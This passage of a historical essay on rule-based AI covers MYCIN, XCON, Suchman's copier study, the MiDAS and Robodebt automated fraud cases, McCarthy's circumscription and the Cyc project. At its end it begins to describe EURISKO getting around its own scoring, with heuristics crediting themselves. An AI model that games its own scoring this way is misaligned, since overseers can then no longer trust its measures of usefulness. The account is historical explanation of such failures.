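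MYCIN contained some everyday knowledge. One rule concluded that a male patient was not pregnant. Other rules used alcoholism as a factor only if the patient was over 17, on the assumption that younger people are not alcoholics. Clancey noted that this link is uncertain, though MYCIN treated it as fixed. Those rules could not account for heavy drinking in a 16-year-old.

People handle such assumptions more flexibly. *Common Sense Reasoning*, the last part of McCarthy's lecture, gives the example of a customer who orders a bird cage and a builder who leaves off the top. A judge will side with the customer, who did not need to mention that birds fly. But if the builder includes a top and the customer refuses to pay the full price because the bird is a penguin, the judge will side with the builder, because the customer should have mentioned that the bird couldn't fly. People assume that a bird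 can fly until they have a reason not to. McCarthy was developing a form of logic for such assumptions, one of several attempts to give programs the knowledge they lacked.

### "Unrecognized response"

McCarthy also reported that MYCIN returned only "unrecognized response" when a user entered a bacterium that was not on its list. The bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease, for example, were understood only after MYCIN was finished, so somebody would have had to add them.

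Another story has MYCIN giving this reply to someone who says that the patient is dead. It is best treated as an anecdote, because McCarthy's lecture connects the message with new bacteria instead. The story is plausible, since MYCIN could not represent death and users could type only single words or standard phrases. If a user had typed "dead" when asked for the site of the infection, for example, the word would not have matched any expected answer.

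The message sounds obtuse, but this failure was much safer than the cholera advice, because the doctor at least learned that MYCIN could not use what he had typed. Cholera bacteria got past this check because MYCIN evidently had an entry for them, so it proceeded as it would with any other organism. The check detected only unfamiliar words, so it could not catch an unfamiliar situation described in familiar terms. MYCIN's builders were open about its closed vocabulary, and one of their conditions for using the method was that a limited set of terms could describe the problem.

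### Whose common sense?

McCarthy's complaint was that MYCIN gave a recommendation for a cholera case without warning that the case lay outside its subject. One reply is that his test was unfair, because cholera is an infection of the intestines and MYCIN covered infections of the blood and meningitis. This is a good defence of MYCIN's medical knowledge, but it does not address the missing warning.

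Another reply is that the doctor was supposed to supply the common sense. McCarthy largely accepted this. He expected a physician to know that the diarrhoea needed treatment and to look elsewhere for how to treat it. In the discussion after the lecture, an audience member suggested that the patient is safe only if at least two of the three actors (program, physician and patient) have common sense. McCarthy answered that it was unclear whether MYCIN needed any, but he was more confident that many other kinds of program did.

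The second reply works better for cholera than for the tetracycline rule. Any doctor can be expected to notice that a cholera patient is losing fluid. But doctors consult a specialist system because they lack some of the specialist's knowledge, which may include the reason behind a drug rule. MYCIN could not supply that reason, and without it a doctor would struggle to judge when to overrule the program's rejection of a drug.

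Nobody had to rely on this division of labour in practice, because MYCIN's builders never ran the hospital ward tests they had intended, and they retired its knowledge of infectious diseases in 1978. The cholera recommendation therefore came from a critic's test, and no patient received two weeks of tetracycline because of it. McCarthy gives no date or transcript for the test. He asked experts in the field whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN on cassettes to doctors with microcomputers. Some thought so, if it could be kept up to date with new tests, diagnoses and drugs. Others said it was not even close to usable outside experiments, because it had no information about its own limitations. McCarthy suspected that this second opinion came partly from programmers' habit of assuming that their users are idiots.

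## Rule-based systems at work: computer orders, photocopiers and welfare claims

MYCIN never went into routine use, but the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation routinely used R1, another program built from production rules. R1 began in 1978 as a joint project with John McDermott's group at Carnegie Mellon University, and Digital later called it XCON.

### Filling in the order

A typical computer in Digital's main line, the VAX, had about 90 components, including cabinets, peripheral devices and cables. Salespeople had to order these separately and sometimes left things out, so customers received hardware without the right cables. Someone who orders a disk drive assumes a cable will come with it, and XCON was designed to add such unstated requirements to the order.

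Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, describe how XCON processed computer orders. XCON took a customer's purchase order, worked out what Digital had to add or replace to make it complete and consistent, and drew diagrams showing where each component went. A typical rule applied when the program was placing modules in a box and had already chosen the next one. The program then checked the panel for space. Because each rule specified a situation and the next step, XCON seldom had to try out alternatives.

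XCON executed its rules literally but did not take the customer's order literally. It could add a missing cable because someone had written a rule that called for one and because its database described the parts, about 4,000 of them in the first prototype.

By 1986 XCON configured over 97% of the orders Digital received for VAX-11 systems. It is usually said to have got 95–98% of its configurations right, and its savings are usually estimated at $25 million a year, but these figures are repeated without any explanation of how people judged an order correct or what Digital would otherwise have spent. Bobrow and his colleagues give no measurements of their own for either figure, but they do explain how XCON saved money. Customers paid once their machines were working, so a missing part delayed payment. XCON also configured orders more consistently than the technical editors it replaced, which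 let Digital tune its factory to a more standard product. The three researchers worked on expert systems themselves, but they wrote the article to lower expectations of the technology, which makes their praise of XCON more credible.

### The cost of keeping up

The prototype that Digital tested in early 1980 had about 750 rules and made many mistakes. Digital almost cancelled the project three times, because the word "expert" had led people to expect good results immediately. Turning the prototype into a product took more than 50 person-years, and the rule base grew to about 3,500 rules.

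Bobrow and colleagues break down 2,500 of the added rules. Roughly half improved how XCON did its original job, with slightly under 40% of the total making major refinements and another 10% making minor ones. About 35% dealt with new types of computer, and the remaining 15% extended the task to work such as laying out cables and arranging racks on the floor.

Soloway et al. (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules after seven years. About half of them changed every year, which works out to about 60 a week. They called XCON's performance satisfactory but said it was becoming harder to change. Digital was writing a successor in a new rule language to make maintenance easier.

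Digital also had to organise staff to maintain the program. One group sorted reported problems by cause: a wrong description in the parts database, a wrong rule, a missing rule, a mistake in the input, or confusion by the person reporting the problem. For every cause except confusion, a specific person was responsible for finding the right information and correcting the system. Under this arrangement, MYCIN's cholera advice would have led to a new rule if somebody had reported it.

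XCON is the main evidence that expert systems did not simply fail. It was still brittle, because it could not configure a new product until someone wrote rules for it. But Digital knew in advance when it would introduce a product, and configuration errors came to light when someone tried to assemble the computer. The company could therefore keep finding conditions the rules had missed and paying people to add them. Few subjects offer both advantages, and even XCON remained expensive to maintain.

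Xerox took a different approach with Pride, a program for engineers designing the rollers and belts that carry paper through a copier. Its builders assumed that some design knowledge would always be missing. One constraint required an idler roller to be at least 1.2 times as wide as the roller driving it. If a design broke this constraint, Pride tried the stored advice, which was to widen the idler or narrow the driving roller. If that failed, for example because nobody made rollers of the required size, Pride prompted the engineer for help. Pride was still in testing in 1986, so there was no record yet of how well this worked in daily use.

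### What the photocopier could detect

Users complained that one of Xerox's photocopiers was "too complicated", which puzzled its designers. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at the company's Palo Alto Research Center, spent about 20 hours watching new users in offices. They were visibly confused, but she could not work out why from her notes, so she decided she needed video.

For her next study, *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), Suchman recorded first-time users of the same model, which now had an "expert help system", a rule-based program that displayed instructions on a screen. She encouraged people to work in pairs, and some did. Two people sharing a job have to tell each other what they think is going on, so their conversation gave her a record of their reasoning. She chose tasks that she had seen cause trouble, then left the users to work on them.

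Users first answered questions about the kind of original they had and the copies they wanted. The help system used their answers to select a plan, a list of steps with requirements for each. To choose an instruction, the program started from the last step and worked back to the first requirement that the machine did not yet meet, much as MYCIN worked back from a diagnosis to a question. The machine had sensors that detected, for example, whether a cover was closed and whether the document handler held paper, and it registered the options users selected on the screen. It could not detect what they said, what was on the page, or even whether an original was on the glass.

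The program often had enough information to give the right instructions. When one pair repeated a job at a reduced size, it skipped the instructions for placing the document because the cover was already closed, although it had no record that they had done the job before. Later the same pair copied a bound document to make a loose master copy, and wanted to make two-sided copies from the master. Their answers on the screen still described a bound document, so the program told them to start copying the bound document again. One of them opened and closed part of the machine, saying, "Maybe it'll think we're done." This didn't work, and they eventually changed the answer about the binding.

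Another pair wanted four copies of a three-page document. The machine needed all three pages in the handler at once, but they apparently did not read the on-screen instruction to do this. Older copiers took one page at a time, so the pair put in the first page and pressed "Start".

| What the users did | What they meant by it | What the machine detected | What the screen showed next |
|---|---|---|---|
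| Put page 1 in the handler | Copy the first of three pages | Paper in the handler | Press "Start" |
| Pressed "Start" | Make four copies of page 1 | "Start" selected | Copies made, remove the original |
| Took out page 1 | Make room for page 2 | Handler empty | Remove the copies |
| Put in page 2 | Begin the second page | Paper in the handler | Remove the original |

By the last row, the users were ready to copy page 2, while the program was still finishing the job it had recorded. One of them read out the instruction to remove the original and replied that she had moved it and put in the second. The copying stalled because the users thought the machine had to act next, while the program required an empty handler.

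Every action had matched the plan, so the program reported no error. It had made four copies of whatever was in the handler, exactly as its settings specified. The users had made the first mistake, but the screen then made it harder to find. People take a new instruction to mean that they carried out the last one correctly, but the program displayed one whenever the sensors gave the right reading.

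Suchman conceded that a designer could add a test for this case, such as a check for more than one page. But somebody would have to think of the test in advance, whereas a person in the room could have recognized the misunderstanding when one of the users asked aloud, "So it made four of the first?" She expected some misunderstandings to be easier to test for than others.

Her recordings are very good evidence of how a misunderstanding develops, because anyone can replay them and compare what the users said with what the machine registered. They cannot show how common such misunderstandings were, since she chose difficult tasks and inexperienced users. The consequences were also minor, amounting to a few wasted sheets of paper.

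### Michigan's fraud findings

The same design, a program that infers what a person is doing from a few recorded facts, can do far more harm when a government uses it to accuse people. In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to look for fraud in unemployment claims.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan has described how MiDAS worked. The system searched claimants' records for discrepancies and flagged them. It then sent out a questionnaire, used the response to decide whether the claimant had committed fraud, and started to collect the money, if necessary by intercepting tax refunds and taking part of their wages. It made the fraud decision using logic trees, which are branching sequences of if-then tests. According to Justia's case summary, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023),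 MiDAS found fraud if a claimant failed to return the questionnaire or chose certain multiple-choice answers.

Many of the discrepancies came from averaging. Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for the first five weeks of a quarter, loses her job, and claims benefit for the remaining eight. She correctly reports no wages for those eight weeks, and her employer correctly reports $6,500 for the quarter. If the agency spreads the $6,500 evenly over 13 weeks, she appears to have earned $500 every week and hidden $4,000 of wages while claiming benefit. If the questionnaire then goes to an address she has left, MiDAS will determine that she committed fraud.

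The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped letting the computer decide such cases in August 2015 and later reviewed the findings that nobody had appealed. It published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency had decided the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
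| Flagged by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together these percentages imply that the agency reversed about 70% of the findings. The better-known figure of 93% comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) made clear.

A reversal did not always mean that the person had been entitled to the money. The agency said of its final review that in most of the reversed cases people had received benefits they should not have had, but had not intended to commit fraud, though it had an interest in presenting the results this way. An earlier progress report, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), attributed 72% of the reversals up to then to wages averaged over a quarter. That report covered cases in which staff had played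 some part, while the final review also included the larger number that the computer had decided alone.

The fraud allegations from this period involved 49,910 people. The agency said refunds totaled more than $20.8 million. State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019) reported that this money had gone to nearly 40,000 residents and that about 500 had yet to claim theirs. The 40,000 may include people who had paid nothing, since the agency owed a refund in only 13% of the cases it had reversed by May 2017.

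Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records, obtained by the *Detroit Free Press*, that point to a source of these errors other than the rules: a fault in importing data. Because of this fault, MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed. This was a malfunction, and fixing it would not have improved the logic trees.

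People inside and outside the agency objected to the rules themselves. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director of the agency, testified that he had recommended against the fraud decision trees and that nobody acted on his advice, according to a later opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. In September 2015 the federal Department of Labor told the agency that every finding of fraud required a complete investigation, with a chance for the claimant to reply, and that an automated system could not make such a finding. The agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, answered that her staff had spent countless hours searching the manuals and had found no such limit. The department formally ruled against the practice in November. It also disallowed the use of averaged wages to show that someone had worked in a particular week.

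The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency settled one lawsuit in 2017 by committing to the practices it had adopted after switching off the automatic decisions, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). In another, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), Chief Judge Sutton ruled for two officials, Geskey and Moffet-Massey, because the four remaining claimants had not shown that the procedures they challenged broke any clearly established law. Those procedures offered several protections before anyone lost benefits. The ruling spared the officials from liability but did not endorse the fraud findings.

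### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, soon known as Robodebt, that compared the income that welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with the tax office's annual figures. If the two disagreed and the recipient did not supply payslips or similar evidence, the department spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights it covered. It then recalculated the person's benefits from this average and demanded repayment of any excess.

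The error is the same as in the Michigan example, but it can affect more payments because the income is averaged over a year. The woman's $6,500 becomes $250 a fortnight when spread over 26 fortnights, so five weeks of work affect every benefit payment she received that year. Whether this creates a debt depends on how much a recipient may earn before losing benefit.

Australian law based entitlement on a person's income in each fortnight, which an average does not establish. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had calculated by averaging was invalid. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and found that government lawyers had pointed out the conflict with the law in 2014, before the scheme began.

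Justice Bernard Murphy of the same court set out the scale in June 2021, when he approved a class action settlement. The government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and had recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. It agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation on top of refunds and cancelled debts. These figures do not give an error rate comparable to Michigan's, because some of the 433,000 may really have been overpaid. The averages could not prove it, so the debts were unlawful either way.

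### Missing context or a bad rule

Literal rule-following explains less about MiDAS and Robodebt than it seems to, although both programs did apply their rules as written and writers often group them with stories of machines that took instructions too literally. It helps to ask whether the rule would have been a good one if someone who knew the facts had applied it.

The copier's rule was sound. Users should take their original out of the handler when a job is finished, and the instruction was unsuitable only because these users had two more pages to copy. MYCIN's tetracycline rule was also sound, since it was right for nearly every child. Neither program took account of the context, and each would have produced the right result if it had held one more fact and a rule for using it.

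MiDAS's rule inferred fraud from unanswered questionnaires, which was a mistake because fraud requires intent and an unanswered letter is very weak evidence of intent. More information about a claimant might have shown that she was guilty, but her silence would still have been a poor reason to think so. A conscientious clerk who applied this rule to the same letters would have accused the same people.

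Averaging is harder to classify. It relies on the unstated condition that earnings were steady, so it gives the right answer for someone with a regular wage. It might have been a reasonable way to choose which files a person should check. In both countries, officials made the mistake of choosing to treat the result as proof, some of them after lawyers had warned against it. Computers made it easy to apply a bad rule tens of thousands of times, but describing these as cases of computers following instructions literally understates the officials' responsibility.

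### What a human reviewer could add

One defence of automated decisions is that human officials apply rules rigidly too. Michigan's own figures support this. Investigators had handled the cases in the second row of the table, and the agency still reversed 44% of them. Averaged wages were the commonest reason for reversal in cases that staff had worked on, so the staff had evidently applied the same bad rule. In the year to September 2016, after the computer had stopped deciding fraud cases, judges reversed or changed 41% of all the agency decisions that came before them on appeal. (People tend to appeal when they think they can win, and hearings often bring out new facts, so the rate for decisions in general was probably lower.)

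Written procedures, however, do not capture everything officials do. In an earlier study of office work, Suchman (1983) argued that no procedure is complete, and that staff have to work out exactly what it means in each case. If she is right, an agency that automates the written procedure also removes this unwritten step, and may not notice because its manuals never described it.

The difference between 85% and 44% is consistent with her argument but does not prove it. Nobody assigned cases to investigators at random, and those that MiDAS referred may have differed from the rest, perhaps because more of the claimants had replied. The agency's reasons for its reversals are more informative. In 15% of the reversals it had made by May 2017, staff had contacted the claimant and obtained previously unavailable information. In another 7.5%, the information had arrived after the original decision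 and was already in the file. Reviewers corrected these cases because they had facts that the first decision lacked, which suggests that a reviewer who sees only the computer's record will add little.

Before Robodebt, Australian compliance officers could get such facts by asking employers for payslips when the figures did not match. The scheme passed this work to the recipients, who might have to find records from a job they had left years earlier. It used average income for anyone who could not find the records or never saw the letter.

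Both agencies still relied on a person to supply the missing context, but that person was now the one under suspicion, and the agencies treated a failure to reply as an answer. DWIM also did this when a programmer didn't respond in time, but the programmer could usually type `UNDO` if the correction was wrong. A claimant in Michigan had 30 days to appeal before the decision became final and the agency began to collect.

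## Attempts to write common sense down, 1977 to the present

Digital's staff kept XCON working by adding conditions its rules had missed. Douglas Lenat, who left Stanford in 1984 to work for a research consortium in Texas, noticed that many such conditions have little to do with a program's subject. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) gives the example of a rule an expert might type into a medical system: if the doctor asks the patient "Do you have X?" and the patient says yes, conclude that the patient has X.

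The rule works well for headaches, but eventually a patient lies about something like a family history of insanity, and the system makes a wrong diagnosis. (A patient with something to hide would more often say no, but one who wants a prescription might claim a pain he doesn't have.) The system's maintainer then adds "unless X is something the patient might lie about". Since the program has no information about lying, she must also list the topics, such as illegal drugs or country of birth, and revise the list as people become embarrassed about new things. The rule can still fail if the patient misheard the question or remembered wrongly.

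Experts overlook these exceptions because they read the rule with knowledge that the program lacks. Lenat and his colleagues demonstrated this by replacing the meaningful words with arbitrary labels:

If the result of F083(A, B, C) was D, then conclude F002(B, C).

The program could do no more with the original rule than with this one. "Asked in interview" was a function that returned yes, no or unknown, much like a laboratory test, and nothing in the program linked it to people who might have reasons to lie.

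### The boat and its oars

From 1977 onwards, McCarthy wrote about what he called the qualification problem, which is that a rule about what will happen in ordinary life needs more qualifications than anyone can list. His best-known example comes from an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. He imagined someone who hears the standard solution and objects that the boat might leak or have no oars. If you add that the boat is sound, the objector suggests that a sea monster might swallow it. You can answer each objection but never run out of new ones, and anyone who understands the puzzle ignores them all.

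The problem arises even with simple facts. In his working notes, *Common sense database* (1986), McCarthy asked how a general database should express the facts about using a boat. His first attempt amounts to a rule that it is possible to go by boat between two places if water connects them, with no conditions about leaks or oars.

His remedy was to give the rule one exception that stands for all the others:

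boat(b) ∧ water-connects(x, y) ∧ ¬abnormal(b) → can-cross(b, x, y)

A default rule holds unless there is a reason against it. For example, a boat can cross the water between two places unless the boat is abnormal. Under a principle McCarthy called circumscription, the program assumes that as few things are abnormal as the known facts allow. McCarthy included circumscription in an outline for a 1984 address, in which he also planned to explain why common sense does not exactly fit production rules.

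Suppose the program also has rules that classify a boat as abnormal if it leaks or has no oars. A red boat and a blue boat are on the bank, and the program has a record that the blue one leaks. The blue boat is therefore abnormal, and the default gives no conclusion about it. Nothing on record makes the red boat abnormal, so the program concludes that it can cross. Then someone reports that the red boat's oars are missing. The red boat becomes abnormal too, and the program withdraws its conclusion. This cannot happen in ordinary logic, where a new fact can add conclusions but never cancel one.

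This is an improvement because the program can act without first checking every possible fault, and people can add exceptions under the word "abnormal" without rewriting the rule about boats. But someone still has to supply those exceptions. Suppose the owner has chained the red boat to a post, and its oars are in place. Anyone on the bank can see that the boat can't leave, but if nobody has written a rule connecting chains with abnormality, the program still concludes that it can cross.

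Choosing the fewest abnormalities can also give a strange answer. In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott described a program that receives the facts that someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man. By default, things stay as they are unless something abnormal happens. The obvious outcome contains one abnormality, since the shot changes the man from alive to dead. But if the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait, that is also one abnormality, and the man survives. Counting abnormalities therefore gives no reason to prefer the first outcome. Researchers later found ways to exclude the second, but only by adding principles about time or causes.

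### Brittleness and its illustrations

Lenat and his colleagues treated brittleness as a problem with large software in general. They said that programs failed on problems their builders had not foreseen, and that putting knowledge into them took too much labour. They blamed both problems on the lack of broader knowledge for an expert system to fall back on. When a person's specialist knowledge runs out, they use more general knowledge or a comparison with a distant subject, as when a doctor thinks of containing an infection the way an army contains an invasion.

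Lenat often illustrated this with stories about particular programs, and the stories changed as he retold them. In *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, an undated talk given after the 1985 article, he claimed that MYCIN, if asked to help treat a broken bicycle, would tell you what kind of meningitis it had. In a 1994 WIRED interview, *CYC-O*, the example was a rusted car, again diagnosed with meningitis. The best-known version appears in a paper by Panton and colleagues, who took it from a book by Lenat and his collaborator R. V. Guha. A skin disease program asks whether there are spots on the body and what colour they are. The user, describing a 1969 Chevrolet, answers that there are reddish-brown spots, and the program diagnoses measles.

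The same paper includes a story about an expert system that approves a car loan for a man who has stated that he is 18 and that he has worked at the same job for 20 years.

There is no good evidence that any of Lenat's stories was a recorded run, so they are better treated as teaching examples, whatever incidents may lie behind them. The Chevrolet story is set out like a transcript, but it gives no date, user or program name. The loan program is also unnamed. MYCIN was real, but it asked its own questions and accepted only short answers, so a user could not have just asked it about a bicycle and would have had to make up laboratory results for one. McCarthy's cholera test at least has a named program and a named critic.

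The loan example is more useful than the car example. The user in the Chevrolet story is being perverse, whereas a wrong figure on a loan form could be a typing error or an ordinary lie. The loan program also has the applicant's age and his years in the job, and needs only a rule for comparing them. A programmer could add a line to reject anyone whose years in the job exceed his age. That would catch this applicant, whose figures put the start of his job two years before his birth, but not an 18-year-old who claims 17 years. A minimum working age would catch both, but it would wrongly reject a former child actor, so even a rule about two numbers runs into the qualification problem.

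### Encoding an encyclopedia

Lenat's remedy was Cyc, a program whose name comes from "encyclopedia". Work began in 1984 and was planned to take ten years. He and his colleagues thought a computer would need common sense before it could read books or learn for itself, so people would have to write that common sense down.

They planned to begin with about 400 articles, each of a different type, from a one-volume desk encyclopedia. For each article, they would first record the stated facts in frames, which are records with named slots such as colour or ingredients. They would move each fact up to the most general concept it applied to, so most of what they wrote about irrigation, for instance, ended up under transporting. Then they would write down what the article's author had assumed readers already knew.

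This last step produced most of the interesting material. From a three-sentence article on coke, the fuel made from coal, the team extracted the facts that half a piece of coke is still a piece of coke, and that people run an industrial process only if its effects or products are worth more than what goes into it. Longer articles also left facts unstated between sentences. A reader told that Napoleon died on St Helena and that Wellington was saddened can infer that Wellington outlived Napoleon, because Wellington must have been alive to hear the news.

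After the first 400 articles, a larger staff would encode each of the remaining 30,000 or so by copying a similar entry and changing the details. An entry on Britannia metal, for example, would start as a copy of the one on pewter. Lenat and his colleagues estimated that this would take about 150 person-years at one paragraph per person per day. (Lenat's talk puts the whole decade's work at about 250.) In autumn 1985 an average article needed dozens of new common-sense frames, but the team guessed that after a few thousand articles the rate would settle at about one new frame for every ten.

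Cyc also offered an answer to who specifies what counts as abnormal, which McCarthy's formula left open. When an expert entered the rule about the patient's symptoms, Cyc would prompt the expert to classify "asked in interview", and the expert would point to "querying". Existing entries stated that a query is a form of two-way communication, and that communication works only if each party understands the other and wants to communicate. Another entry required memory to be accurate. Cyc could reverse these requirements to produce six ways the rule could fail. One was that the patient did not want to tell the doctor the truth. Another was that the doctor did not want to ask the question, which Cyc could rule out as unlikely because doctors provide a service to patients.

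So nobody would need to write a medical rule about lying, and Cyc could use the same general entries to find exceptions to a rule about job interviews. This is a much better method than patching one rule at a time. But the exceptions came from requirements that somebody had entered, and Lenat and colleagues conceded that one could always go a level deeper and find more. In his talk, Lenat mentioned that the doctor might not be a doctor, or that there might never have been two people in the room. He also said he and his team had made the example up, although the exceptions "came up automatically" as they followed it through. The example therefore demonstrates the idea but does not measure how many wrong diagnoses Cyc would have prevented.

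### What became of the plan

Ten years later, Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that the program had taken a person-century of work. Its staff had written roughly a million assertions by hand, using about 100,000 concepts. One assertion was that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. Heart surgery is an exception, so Cyc treated nearly every assertion as a default and stored it in one or more contexts, each with its own assumptions. One context assumed, among other things, that everyone was healthy and sighted and that there was enough light. The team had also replaced certainty factors like MYCIN's with a comparison of the arguments for and against a conclusion, because dozens of people could not invent consistent numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules.

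Stanford Magazine's *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* (2002) put the cost of the Cyc project by then at $60 million. Liu's essay *Cyc*, which calls the project a failure, puts the eventual cost at $200 million.

| Point in the project | Working time spent | Assertions or rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | about 100 person-years | about 1 million |
| 2002 | 600 person-years | 1.5 million |
| After 40 years | 2,000 person-years | 30 million |

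The last figure for working time is eight times what Lenat predicted in his talk. The counts of assertions are less informative. Cycorp, which took over the project in the 1990s, gives a count of some 25 million in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Lenat called the exact number a red herring, because one general assertion can replace many specific ones. Cyc had entries for about a thousand occupations, and its staff wrote one assertion that people in one occupation are rarely in another, instead of a million separate ones for pairs such as surgeon and mason.

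Cyc's uses were more modest than its ambition. In 1995 Lenat described a prototype that searched personnel records for violations of common sense, such as employees hired before they were born or listed as their own emergency contacts. It would presumably have caught the young borrower. *Evaluating CYC* (Davis, 2016) lists reported applications in web search, question answering and intelligence analysis. Davis, a computer scientist who works on common sense, wrote that AI researchers on the whole regarded Cyc as "a very elaborate failure" and that few outsiders used it. He added that its customers had funded it for 30 years, so they were presumably satisfied.

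People who have examined Cyc's contents disagree about it. Marcus (2023), in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, quotes a researcher whose group had used Cyc's representations for decades and who still considered it the most advanced knowledge base for the range of thoughts it could express. Davis (2020), in *Question templates in the CycIC training set*, studied test questions that Cyc had generated and found mostly a huge taxonomy and "a random collection of inference techniques". Both may be right, since even if a language can express almost anything, the program may not be able to draw the right conclusions from what people have written in it.

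### Vaughan Pratt's questions

Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, carried out the best-known outside test in 1994, when he visited the project with a list of questions that a program with common sense might answer. The student paper *CYC* (Stoffer, 2000) quotes some of them. In one, Tom is 3 inches taller than Dick, who is 2 inches taller than Harry, and the program has to work out how much taller Tom is than Harry. Other questions are whether Tom could be taller than himself, or shorter than Dick.

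Pratt never got to ask Cyc these questions, because it became clear early in the session that they were too hard. He tried simpler things instead. Finney (2001) summarises Pratt's findings in *Re*, a message to a mailing list.

| Cyc had the information that | But not that |
|---|---|
| bread is food | bread is not a drink |
| lack of food causes hunger, and people can die of starvation | hunger and starvation are related |
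| some planets are larger than others | the planets have particular sizes |
| the Earth has an atmosphere | the sky is blue |

Pratt later told Stanford Magazine that Cyc had information about soup coming in eight-ounce quantities but not about people dying without food. This account and the entry on starvation can both be right, despite the apparent conflict. Cyc could have contained both facts in the second row and still been unable to conclude that someone without food might die, if nothing linked hunger with starvation.

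Finney had the impression that each answer depended on whether someone had entered that particular fact. Cyc's general knowledge was supposed to prevent this. The test was short, however, and Cyc had about half a million rules at the time. By Stoffer's account, Pratt conceded that his expectations had been too high. Cycorp did better in a 1998 Pentagon competition, where each team had to encode 300 pages of material and then answer complicated questions about it. The company claimed that Cyc had outscored all the other systems combined. Finney thought the two results were consistent, because the competition tested how well Cyc combined facts that people had just given it, while Pratt had tested the knowledge it already had.

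Pratt blamed the approach and argued that researchers should improve how machines reason instead of filling them with facts. Lenat accused such critics of "physics envy", meaning that they hoped to find a few elegant equations for thought. He said his approach was the only way until somebody found such equations.

### Is the background a list?

Other critics thought that no one could write common sense down. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued this since the first edition of *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. In one of his later examples, he noted that people can get in and out of a deck chair, a dentist's chair or a beanbag. He held that they do this by skill, which depends on having a body that bends and on living among people who use furniture. If you try to replace the skill with facts about chairs, you need more facts about when those facts apply, and so on without end.

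Terry Winograd, who had built one of the most admired language programs of the 1970s, reached a similar view with Fernando Flores in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986). They imagined someone who asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told that there is, in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is true but useless, and a better definition of "water" would not fix it, because someone trying to find out what had made photographic plates damp might want to hear about any source of moisture. What counts as water depends on why someone is asking, and Winograd and Flores argued that this background can never be made fully explicit.

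Lenat's 1985 plan already contained a reply to the argument about endless facts. He and his colleagues acknowledged that explaining each assumption with further assumptions might go on forever, but reported that in practice the process ended "rather fast", in basic facts about human motivation, economics and everyday physics. They also found that most of what an article left unstated was facts about other concepts, not procedures. If they were right, understanding an encyclopedia takes far less of the bodily skill Dreyfus described than using a chair does.

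This reply is reasonable, but it came from the people doing the encoding, when they had worked on only a few articles. Clancey had said that an explanation can stop when it reaches something the listener already understands. Lenat's team stopped at facts that were basic to them, but a program might not be able to use those facts without the rest of what a person has. Contexts do not remove the difficulty either, because Cyc's staff could write one context for thirsty people and another for damp photographic plates, but the program would still have to work out which one applied to the speaker. Choosing the context is much of what Winograd and Flores meant by background.

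Pratt's results did not settle whether Cyc needed more facts about food, as Lenat could argue, or would always need more, as Dreyfus could. (The argument changed later, when programs acquired much of their common sense from text without anyone writing it out as rules.) The 1985 plan had proposed a relevant test, which was to count the new common-sense frames that each further article required. A fall towards one new frame for every ten articles would have favoured Lenat, while a count that stayed in the dozens per article would have favoured his critics. In 2016 Davis was still asking Cycorp to publish how close it had come to encoding the original 400 articles, and whether that remained the goal.

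## From instructions to goals: programs that chose their own steps, 1976 to 2026

Lenat built Cyc to supply the conditions that people leave out of rules and instructions. More of these conditions matter when a person states only a result and lets a program find the steps. Someone who types `rm *.o` has chosen the action herself, so anything she leaves out concerns only that deletion. If she tells a program to free some disk space, it might delete files, compress them or move them elsewhere, in any order. A program with 20 possible actions has 160,000 possible sequences of four steps (20⁴). She will never look at most of them, and a single harmful sequence can cause trouble if it also meets the goal.

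Someone instructing a program doesn't have to forbid harmful sequences of steps one at a time. A condition such as "no file may disappear unless there is a copy of it" excludes every sequence that loses a file, including those the person never thought of. But the condition has to describe the harm accurately, and the program must not be able to get round it.

### The heuristic that credited itself

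Lenat had already seen a program, EURISKO, get around its own scoring. He conceived it in 1976, eight years before work on Cyc began. *EURISKO* (1983) describes how the program searched for new ideas in several fields and for new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search.

One of its fields was Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of imaginary spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits each. EURISKO simulated battles and adjusted its ratings of the equipment. For example, when it found that a ship could carry enough armour to resist energy guns, it cut the rating of those guns from 500 to 100 out of 1,000. Its fleet won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers then changed the rules in ways that removed most of the fleet's advantages, but EURISKO designed a different fleet and won again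 in 1982. Other players may have disliked these fleets, but the program had met Lenat's goal of designing a winning fleet.

EURISKO rated its heuristics in a similar way. Each had a number called its Worth, which reflected how useful it had been, and the program generally preferred heuristics with a higher Worth. It also recorded who or what had created each concept. According to the journalist Johnson, these records all contained Lenat's name at first, but over time more and more of them contained the names of heuristics.

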